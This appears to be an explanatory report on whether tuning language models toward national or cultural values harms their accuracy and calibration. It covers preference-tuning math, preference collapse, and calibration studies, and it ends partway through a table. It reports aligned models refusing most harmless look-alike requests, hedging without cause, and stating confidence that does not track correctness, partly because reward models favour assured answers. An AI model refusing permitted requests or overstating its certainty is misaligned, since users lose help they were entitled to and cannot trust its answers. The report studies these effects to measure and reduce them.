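# Does tuning AI models toward national or cultural values make them less accurate and less well calibrated?

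## What value tuning is, and how reliability is measured

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. It first learns to do this from ordinary text, and its developers then train it further to behave as they want. Value tuning is further training meant to change which values, norms or viewpoints a model expresses, including whose manners it follows and what it treats as settled or as a matter of opinion. Cultural fine-tuning is value tuning on data about one culture or country, such as survey answers or descriptions of social norms. Nobody has settled whether such tuning makes models less reliable. A model tuned toward a nation's values might get more facts wrong, or it might get the same facts right while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which of its answers are right.

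Governments in South Korea, Japan, India, Europe and the Middle East are now funding their own AI models (김, 2026, *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, ZDNet Korea). Roughly half of South Korea's 51 million people used generative AI applications in February 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026, *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year*). The South Korean government wants to offer everyone a free domestic chatbot, with agents that help people apply for public services and, from 2027, plan for retirement. Someone who asks such an agent about a pension may have little way to judge the answer except by how confident it sounds.

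Models of this kind are often called "sovereign". *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition. Its working definition is a model that domestic institutions develop, that is trained on data reflecting the country's language, culture and values, and that its makers present as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred systems. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Switzerland built such a model, Apertus, partly to keep control over the technology and partly out of concern for data rights and public values.

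Most countries will adapt someone else's model. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes requests from governments for systems that go beyond translation, and a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The company promises that localizing its own consumer products "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A buyer would also want measurements of whether localization changes the facts presented.

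### Where values enter a model

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual training sequence. Developers first train a network with random parameters on large collections of text. This produces a base model, which predicts text but is generally not yet fit for practical use. All training after this stage is called post-training.

A base model already carries values from the text it was trained on. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the cultural content of several widely used datasets, including one from each stage of training. About 65% of the pretraining documents had some cultural content, compared with 12% of the instruction data, 18% of the preference data and under 1% of the data for training reasoning. For the later stages, the model labelled only the prompts, and human annotators agreed rather weakly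 about what counts as cultural. The gap between pretraining and the later stages is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the difference between 12% and 18% may not be. So a model probably absorbs most of what it knows about a country before anyone tunes it.

In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good answers. The examples teach it to follow instructions, but they also contain attitudes. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion through the later stages of training. It found that instruction tuning set those stances and that preference tuning on two popular public datasets then barely changed them.

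Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate scoring model on those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Preference tuning can shift a model's values, despite the findings of *Value Drifts*. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on survey answers typical of one American demographic group or another. Models whose training ended with DPO were more lopsided than their training data. The results probably differ from those of *Value Drifts* because general-purpose preference pairs seldom set one value against another, while opinion pairs almost always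 do. Some developers deliberately use both instruction tuning and preference tuning. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) applies instruction tuning and several kinds of preference tuning to Arabic cultural data, then has a language model grade the answers for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy, but not separately for factual accuracy.

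Developers can also use written principles to tune a model's values. For the first version of Apertus, the developers drew up a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles and surveyed Swiss residents to see whether they agreed with it. A language model then used the charter to judge candidate answers on controversial topics (*Apertus*, 2025). Apertus was trained on these judgments through preference tuning or a similar method.

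Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe the successor's training stages: instruction tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, DPO and, for the smaller of the two models, a final stage of charter alignment. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) quotes the developers' scores for how well the smaller model's answers fit the charter, which were 33 after instruction tuning, 34 after reinforcement learning, 57 after DPO and 67 after charter alignment. OpenAI's published rulebook for its models has a similar role at that company; *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

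Finally, an operator can put instructions before the user's message without changing the model's parameters. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested this by prompting eight models to answer for a named country. Across six countries, seven of the models moved closer to the named country's values, while Llama 3.1 moved further away and its total distance grew by 27%. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) anticipates that models will be adapted through such messages and, separately, because of local laws. This is not strictly value tuning, because the model isn't trained, but a user may see no difference. If something goes wrong, an operator can delete the instruction to restore the old behaviour, whereas undoing training takes more training or an older copy of the model.

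### Wrong answers, refusals, hedging and miscalibration

Suppose a country's last census counted more women than men, and someone asks a tuned model whether it did. If the model answers no, it is wrong. If it declines to discuss population figures, that is a refusal. If it says the matter is disputed when nobody disputes it, that is unwarranted hedging. If it answers yes with 99% certainty, that reply alone doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated, because miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If only 70% of the answers it gives with 99% certainty are right, its confidence in all of them is miscalibrated, including the correct ones.

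People confuse refusals with wrong answers, and how a study counts refusals can decide its result. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* quotes the Apertus developers on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after instruction tuning and 81.5% after alignment, and the larger one went from 2.9% to 67.6%. DPO accounted for most of the rise. On questions like these, a tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would report a large loss of knowledge, while one who excluded them might report no loss. Neither method would show whether the model could still produce the facts.

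Refusals and the quality of answers can also change independently. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) switched 26 models from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish, and nearly all of them scored worse on matching local values. But refusals fell when the prompt gave the model a local persona and rose when it made the model an observer.

Hedging is the hardest of these to score because it is sometimes correct. When experts disagree, a hedged answer is more accurate than an unqualified one, so a tester needs to know the state of the evidence on each question before counting a hedge as a fault. A tuned model may also hedge for reasons of politeness or policy, even when it assigns a high probability to one answer.

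### Internal and stated confidence

Confidence is an estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right, and it can be internal or stated. Internal confidence comes from the model's probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers. It is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. For example, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) takes the probability the model gives to each of the letters A to D and divides it by the sum of the four. For open questions, a tester can ask the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. Stated confidence is what the model writes, in words or as a number, when asked how sure it is.

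A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal signal of whether an answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern of activity inside models that tracks whether an answer is right and another that goes with the confidence they state. Each pattern is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and the two directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04). The accuracy signal was well calibrated, but the stated confidence largely failed to reflect it. A study that measures only stated confidence could therefore conclude that value tuning destroyed the accuracy signal when it is still intact.

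Studies disagree on whether a model's probabilities or its stated confidence is better calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) recounts earlier findings that base models tend to have well-calibrated probabilities and that post-training makes them less so. Researchers therefore turned to stated confidence as a substitute, but found it overconfident too.

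Part of the disagreement is about procedure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when measuring the probability the model assigned to it, its internal confidence. Across five models and four question sets, average internal confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether stated or internal confidence looked better calibrated. Studies comparing a model before and after value tuning therefore need to measure confidence in exactly the same way both times, or a difference in procedure may look like an effect of the tuning.

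### Expected calibration error

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

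where $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ the total. Zero is perfect. Take a model that answers 100 questions, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%, and suppose that tuning leaves every answer as it was but raises every confidence to 95%.

| | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 90% | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
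| Before tuning | 40 | 60% | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| After tuning | 100 | 95% | 69 | 69% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Accuracy is 69% both times. ECE goes from 0.09 to 0.26. A test that reported only accuracy would show no damage.

The tuned half of this example is plausible. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

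Xiao and colleagues point out that a model guessing at random among four options, with 25% confidence in each, has an ECE of zero but is useless, so ECE needs to be read alongside accuracy. ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, relabeling every 95% as 69% would bring the tuned model's ECE down to zero, but its confidence would still be no help in finding the 31 wrong answers. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model's AUROC was about 0.58 before tuning, which is poor, and 0.5 afterwards, which is no better than chance.

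Refusals further complicate these measurements. Suppose tuning had left the confidence levels alone but made the model refuse the 40 questions it was less sure of. Accuracy on the questions it answers would rise to 75%, but the number of right answers a user gets would fall from 69 to 45. ECE would rise to 0.15, because the model was well calibrated on the questions it now refuses. A report that gave only one of these figures would mislead, even though all three are correct.

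### Questions that have a right answer and questions that do not

Accuracy and calibration apply only to questions that have a correct answer. Tuning is supposed to change a model's answer to a value question such as "Should divorce be legal?", so a different answer is not an error. But if tuning changes the answer to a factual question, such as "In what year did this country legalize divorce?", from the right year to a wrong one, the model has become less accurate.

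"What do most people in this country think about divorce?" is a factual question about values. A good survey can answer it, so a model's answer can be right or wrong, and its confidence can be more or less well calibrated. This type of question is the most likely to cause confusion, because researchers often measure cultural fit by asking a model the survey question itself and checking its reply against the majority answer. A high score might mean that the model has adopted the majority's view, or that it reports that view accurately when prompted to answer for the country. Training could improve one without the other. It could even make the model's estimates worse, because a model that has learned to give the majority answer every time might overstate how many people hold it.

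Sahu and colleagues make a related distinction in their labels between culture as knowledge and culture as preference. A request to explain the importance of the Baisakh Purnima festival is labeled knowledge, while a message from a British user who hated the vote for Brexit and asks "What do you think?" is labeled preference. Real conversations mix the two, so a tester has to separate them before scoring.

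### Calibration as a wider idea

A position paper of November 2026 stretches the notion of calibration well beyond ECE. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that several familiar failures are kinds of miscalibration:

- probabilistic, when a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 keeps producing 7;
- semantic, when confidence does not reflect correctness, which is the kind that ECE measures;
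- distributional, when outputs cover too little of the range of valid answers, as when a model gives the same reply to a divisive survey question nearly every time;
- metacognitive, when a model misjudges its own competence.

They count needless refusals as metacognitive failures because, in their view, the model overestimates the probability of harm. That explanation fits accidental refusals, but it fits badly when a government or a charter has asked for the refusal, since the model is then following a policy and may not have estimated the probability of harm at all. Counting refusals separately avoids having to decide whether each one is a metacognitive failure.

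The paper's main text describes a trade-off in which making a model more helpful and safe systematically degrades its calibration, but its statement of limitations calls the precise relationship between alignment objectives, output diversity and calibration an open empirical question. The second wording is safer for value tuning, because most of the evidence for the trade-off concerns preference tuning in general. Developers' technical reports do not help settle the question, since Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in those for the major models released since GPT-4. A government choosing a model to adapt will therefore not find a baseline calibration figure there.

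### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers can test the effect of value tuning by comparing three copies of one base model. They train one copy on value data for a country and another on an equal amount of value-neutral data, using the same method, language and answer format for both. The third copy gets no further training. They then ask all three the same questions and record accuracy, internal and stated confidence, and refusals.

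Comparing the neutral copy with the untouched one measures the effect of tuning itself, and comparing the value copy with the neutral copy measures the effect of the values. Much of the literature compares a tuned model only with the same model before tuning, which combines the two effects. For example, *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on the World Values Survey can change scores on a general knowledge test, but the before-and-after figures alone cannot show whether the values caused the change or whether training on any short survey answers would have done the same.

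A neutral copy is hard to make because its tuning data should resemble the value data in everything except the values. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) comes close. It tuned models on generated dialogues between people in social situations. For a control, it used the same procedure but replaced the characters' goals with the goal of sharing facts about a culture. Tuning on these factual dialogues did not shift the models' values, as a control of this kind requires.

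The untouched copy is also a problem, because base models do not reliably answer in the required form. Liu and colleagues start each training sequence with instruction tuning for this reason. The practical remedy is to give all three copies the same short, neutral instruction tuning beforehand.

The questions should cover plain facts unrelated to the tuned values, facts that fit poorly with those values, and facts about what people believe. Where the value-tuned copy gets a fact wrong or omits it, the tester should ask again in another form, such as multiple choice. If the right option still gets most of the probability, the model has retained the fact but suppressed it. The test also has to be large, because with 100 questions and accuracy near 69%, chance alone shifts the score by about five points, enough to hide a mild effect of a few points.

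The stage-by-stage releases of Apertus 1.5 let outsiders run part of this test today by measuring calibration after each stage. But each stage changes both the method and the data, so a drop in calibration would have several possible causes.

Liu and colleagues come closest to the full design. They built 11 training sets from American survey questions, changing the mix in steps of ten percentage points from entirely one group's opinions to entirely another's. They trained three base models on these sets using five sequences of training methods, then tested them on eight general benchmarks. Performance did not change systematically with the mix of opinions, although post-training itself could raise or lower it relative to the base model. This is some evidence that general ability depends less on which values a model is tuned toward than on whether it is tuned at all. However, the study covers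 only models of seven or eight billion parameters and groups within one country, and its benchmarks measure task performance, not calibration. Every training set also consisted of opinions, so the main comparison doesn't include a value-neutral version of the model.

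## How preference tuning changes accuracy and confidence

Developers usually tune values with the same methods they use to make a model polite and helpful, so some of the effects of value tuning would occur whatever values the model learned. Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, with a modest gain in ability. That description fits accuracy fairly well but not confidence. In most of the open models that researchers have measured, post-training makes the probabilities a model assigns to its answers a worse guide to which answers are right, sometimes much worse.

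### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is any loss of ability or reliability that comes from training a model to behave as people want. Early evidence was mixed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that modest interventions such as prompting did not compromise the performance of large models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, found that RLHF made the model score worse than its predecessor GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in training steps that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and raters liked the resulting answers just as much.

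These tests measured ability. Calibration entered the discussion in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had become poorly calibrated after RLHF. Xiao and colleagues' work on restoring calibration treats that report as the first observation of a general problem.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares the released base and post-trained versions of seven models from Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. After post-training, accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, by three points or less in each case. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.07 or lower in every base model and between 0.33 and 0.66 in every post-trained one.

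After post-training, the smallest Gemma model answered 14.2% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.66, which implies an average confidence of about 80% if it was overconfident in every confidence band. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% before post-training to over 90% after it, with no matching gain in accuracy. The released versions include every stage of post-training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

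An average can also hide a large local loss. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a Qwen model of four billion parameters with a variant of DPO, using 647 pairs of answers about company filings to the US financial regulator. Yuan repeated the training eight times and tested three tasks:

- pulling the company, section and date out of a passage, where accuracy fell by 0.55 points;
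- writing a structured request to a search tool, where it fell by 3.52 points;
- sorting a question into one of five categories, where it fell by 30 points.

Most of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical answers, whereas sorting requires only a category label. That mismatch might explain why sorting performance collapsed, although Yuan does not claim it as the cause based on three tasks. The lack of sorting examples in the pairs doesn't explain the collapse, since the pairs contained no extraction examples either and extraction barely suffered. These tasks don't test factual knowledge, but the results give a reason to distrust any single figure for the alignment tax of a tuning run.

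Yuan also nearly reported a loss of knowledge that had not occurred. Partway through training, accuracy on extraction was 61.6% when scored by exact match, but 98.8% when "1" counted as a correct answer for "Item 1". The model had kept the information but changed how it wrote its answers. Cultural fine-tuning deliberately changes how a model writes, so an exact-match test could easily make successful tuning look like lost knowledge.

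### Preference collapse

Preference tuning can sharply raise a model's confidence while leaving its accuracy unchanged because of the objective it optimizes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyze the mathematics in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the extreme outcome preference collapse, in which the tuned model almost completely ignores the answer that a minority of raters preferred.

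RLHF assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

If 70 raters in 100 prefer the first answer, then $e^{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}=70/30$, and the first answer's reward is higher by $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

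Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two distributions of answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

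The penalized problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and gathering its terms under one logarithm turns it into a constant minus the divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In words, the tuned model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that everything sums to one. For the two answers in the example, the odds after training are

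$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\times\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. With $\beta$ at 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split of 70 to 30. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula raises 7/3 to the tenth power, so the tuned model favors the majority's answer by about 4,780 to 1, even though the raters are still split 70 to 30.

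| Raters | Reference model | β | Odds after tuning | Probability of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 50–50 | 1 | 2.33 to 1 | 70% |
| 70–30 | 50–50 | 0.5 | 5.44 to 1 | 84.5% |
| 70–30 | 50–50 | 0.1 | 4,780 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 70–30 | 90–10 | 1 | 21 to 1 | 95.5% |
| 70–30 | 10–90 | 1 | 0.26 to 1 | 20.6% |
| 51–49 | 50–50 | 0.1 | 1.49 to 1 | 59.9% |

The rows with a lopsided reference model are still distorted at a $\beta$ of 1. Training multiplies the reference model's initial probabilities into the result, so a model that starts at 10 to 90 ends up favouring the answer most raters rejected. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise that probability. Xiao and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that, with Llama-2-7B, the reference model gave one answer almost all the probability in most pairs of sampled answers. They suspect length is responsible, because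 the probability of a text shrinks with every word.

To address this, they replaced the penalty with one that encourages the model to spread its probability in proportion to the rewards. The first version made a small model produce nonsense, so they applied the change only to answers that were already reasonably likely under the reference model. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, leaving most of the mismatch in place.

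Real training runs stop short of the optimum the formula describes, often because developers end them early. The 2024 paper also includes the caveat that with an imperfect reward model, a $\beta$ other than 1 may correct errors in the rewards as well as distort the result. DPO has the same theoretical optimum, but training can affect preferred and rejected answers unequally. In Yuan's experiment, over 96% of the growth in the gap between them came from making the rejected answers less likely, while the preferred ones hardly changed.

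### From opinions to facts

When raters split over coffee and tea, collapse only makes the model's opinions less diverse, but on a factual question the same sharpening makes the model less well calibrated. Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions, gives its preferred answer a 70% probability each time, and is right 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If its odds are then raised to the tenth power, it still picks the same answers and is right 70% of the time, but its confidence rises to 99.98% and its ECE to 0.30.

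Xiao and colleagues propose that, in practice, a model that has learned to concentrate its probability on one of two written answers also concentrates it on one of the letters A to D, whether or not that letter is correct. They tested four open models of seven or eight billion parameters that they describe as tuned by RLHF or DPO. They pooled questions from three multiple-choice collections (general knowledge, medicine and elementary science) and used 3,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. ECE after preference tuning ranged from 14.22% to 20.10%.

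Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were notably badly calibrated, so the figures do not describe a typical model. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests, and instead used a version that other developers had tuned with a recipe called Tulu.

Their repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, was to train each model a little further on the 3,000 questions with the correct letter as the target. An explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference at this stage. ECE on the test questions fell to between 2.39% and 6.51%, and accuracy rose slightly. On a science test not used in the training, the repair cut ECE by 43% to 83%.

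| Model | After preference tuning: ECE / accuracy | After calibration-aware fine-tuning | After the stronger, regularized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5% / 62.3% | 2.4% / 64.1% | 9.0% / 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% / 43.4% | 3.8% / 44.8% | 4.7% / 60.2% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% / 62.1% | 5.4% / 66.1% | 9.9% / 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% / 63.3% | 6.5% / 65.1% | 9.8% / 83.0% |

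The paper also tested temperature scaling, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by one fixed amount without changing which answer ranks first. This cut ECE by 42% to 60%. If preference tuning had only raised all odds to the same power, as in the worked example, temperature scaling would have reversed the effect almost completely. The damage therefore probably came partly from uniform sharpening and partly from something less regular. Researchers could test this directly by tuning copies of one model at several values of $\beta$ and measuring the ECE of each.

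### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

The last column of the table shows a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In the stronger version, Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy rose by about 17 to 23 points, but ECE was worse than with the simple repair, even though this version included a calibration penalty. To apply the penalty, the method repeatedly sorts answers into ten confidence bands, measures accuracy in each, and pushes the model's confidence toward the measured accuracy.

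They explain the trade-off with a threshold, which is the highest accuracy among models of a given kind that have an ECE of exactly zero. A model below the threshold is in the calibratable regime, where it can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime, where some miscalibration must remain because no perfectly calibrated model of that kind is as accurate.

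The paper also gives an upper bound on ECE for a well-trained model, equal to twice the distance between the model's accuracy and the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could have an ECE from zero to 20%. At 70% accuracy, the upper bound is again 20%, but the lower bound is above zero. If a model's ECE is higher than the upper bound, further training can easily improve the model.

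The claim with the most practical relevance to value tuning is that preference-tuned models are usually below the threshold, which would mean they could regain their lost calibration without losing accuracy. The results in the table support this for these four models. The theory is harder to apply more generally because nobody knows the threshold for any real network, and the authors list finding it as an open problem. The stronger version's large accuracy gains were also limited in scope. On the separate science test, the Llama model scored 79.9% after the stronger version and 80.0% after the simple one.

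Hu and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of the base and post-trained models, in varying proportions, can improve on the post-trained model's accuracy and calibration without further training. A Llama-3.1-8B blend with 70% of the weight on the post-trained model scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the post-trained one. Its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model. For the two largest Gemma models, the best blends beat the post-trained versions by more than four points on MMLU-Pro. The method requires access to both models' parameters, so it can't be used on commercial models available only through an interface. Toxic output also increased as the base model's share of the blend grew.

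### When repeated answers agree

Preference tuning can also make agreement among repeated answers a less reliable measure of confidence, because a model that always gives the same answer gets a high confidence score whether it is right or wrong.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu then grouped similar answers and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. To find which stage of training makes answers more alike, Liu tested Mistral-7B at three stages on 200 questions. All ten answers fell into one group on 0.0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO.

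Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse. The count of fully collapsed questions supports this, though it is only eight of 200 (4.0%). The average number of distinct groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 with instruction tuning and to 8.01 with DPO, so each stage removed about the same amount of variety. The model's developers had set $\beta$ to 0.1, the value at which the theory predicts near-total collapse wherever raters lean clearly one way. The model still gave an average of eight different answers out of ten, far from that theoretical optimum.

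The share varied widely among other models. Liu found 28.5% in the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, 5.5% in a small Llama model and 1.0% in another tuned Mistral, which is no higher than in Qwen's base model. For Tulu-3, built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 0.5%, or one question in 200, after DPO and a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The average number of groups rose from 9.02 to 9.31 during these last stages. The Tulu-3 developers had used preference data from many domains and corrected for the tendency of longer answers to win. Liu's comparison doesn't isolate which of these choices mattered, but it shows that DPO need not produce much collapse.

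The percentages depend heavily on how one decides whether two answers are the same. Liu's main measure compares overlapping pairs of characters, so it detects similar wording, not similar meaning. Longer answers overlap less. On 50 questions, the share for Qwen3-14B dropped from 32% to 8% when Liu let the answers run to 200 tokens, or text fragments, instead of 40. On the full set of 790 questions, a measure meant to capture meaning put the share at 79%, compared with 40% for the character measure. Answers agreed completely on only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions when models were used to check whether one answer logically implied another. The comparison between stages is more reliable than the absolute figures because Liu measured all the stages in the same way.

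When all ten answers fall into one group, agreement can't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. Token-by-token uncertainty within a single answer was still slightly informative on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.60. A tester who relied on repeated sampling would have missed this weakened internal signal.

The Tulu results are also a reason not to rely on one kind of measurement. Xiao and colleagues found an ECE of 19.5% in a DPO-tuned Tulu version of Llama-3.1-8B, using probabilities over answer letters. Liu found almost no loss of variety in Tulu-3's written answers. These findings can both be right, because a model may vary the wording and even the substance of its answers to an open question, yet put nearly all its probability on one letter when it has to answer with a letter.

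### Rewards for sounding sure

Collapse would inflate confidence even if the rewards were perfect. Biased rewards could inflate it further, particularly stated confidence. If raters prefer assured answers to hedged ones, a reward model trained on their choices will score assured answers higher, and the language model will learn to sound sure.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the middle step of this chain. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and attached a random confidence score to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their score (7 to 10 on one, 0 to 3 on the other), both models they tested consistently gave the higher reward to the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high score, the models gave the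 worse answer the higher reward far more often than they did without the scores.

This is good evidence about reward models but only indirect evidence about people. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so the models cannot have learned from raters that "Confidence: 9" beats "Confidence: 2". They may have generalized from people's preference for assertive prose. They may also have picked up an association between high numbers and praise from the text they were first trained on.

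Preference tuning can evidently produce unwarranted hedging as well as unwarranted certainty, depending on what the raters reward. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the model's faults.

*Position* (June 2026), a position paper, argues that people say they want accurate answers but, when judging a particular answer, reward what feels right given their existing beliefs. It cites psychological research in which people treated ideologically convenient claims as more probable, and it predicts that a model trained on such judgements will reproduce the raters' misconceptions. It therefore proposes scoring factual accuracy against calibration tests and forecasting results instead of rater approval. The paper doesn't measure a tuned model, but the mechanism is plausible and would damage accuracy as well as calibration.

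The effect of the reward bias on calibration is less clear than the experiment with attached scores suggests. On a test of commonsense questions, Leng and colleagues found that models tuned by RLHF or DPO stated high confidence more often than the same models before preference tuning. In their main experiment, they trained two instruction-tuned models with ordinary RLHF and measured stated confidence on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE improved for the Llama model in nine of the twelve comparisons, although they summarize the result as a loss of calibration. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The model stated high confidence both before and after the training, so the gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Most of the changes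 for the Mistral model were small.

Leng and colleagues reduced the bias with two methods. In the first, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In the second, they kept the reward model unchanged but adjusted the reward during training, so that high confidence raised the reward for answers that scored above the recent average and lowered it for those that scored below. On commonsense questions without step-by-step reasoning, the second method gave the Llama model an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, at about the same accuracy. Neither method needed questions with known answers, which makes both attractive for value tuning in countries with few good test sets. But both rely on the reward to determine which answers are good, so if raters reward a popular falsehood, these methods teach the model to be confident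 in it.

### Stated confidence before and after tuning

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) directly compared stated and internal confidence in the base and instruction-tuned releases of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. Each model chose the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, then stated the probability that that answer was correct.

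Stated confidence rose and internal calibration got worse in all nine combinations of model and test, but the calibration of stated confidence improved in six.

| Test (Llama-3.1-8B, base → tuned) | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 33.0% → 8.5% | 8.0% → 8.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 16.6% → 23.7% | 0.5% → 5.9% |
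| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 24.0% → 15.9% | 7.7% → 11.5% |

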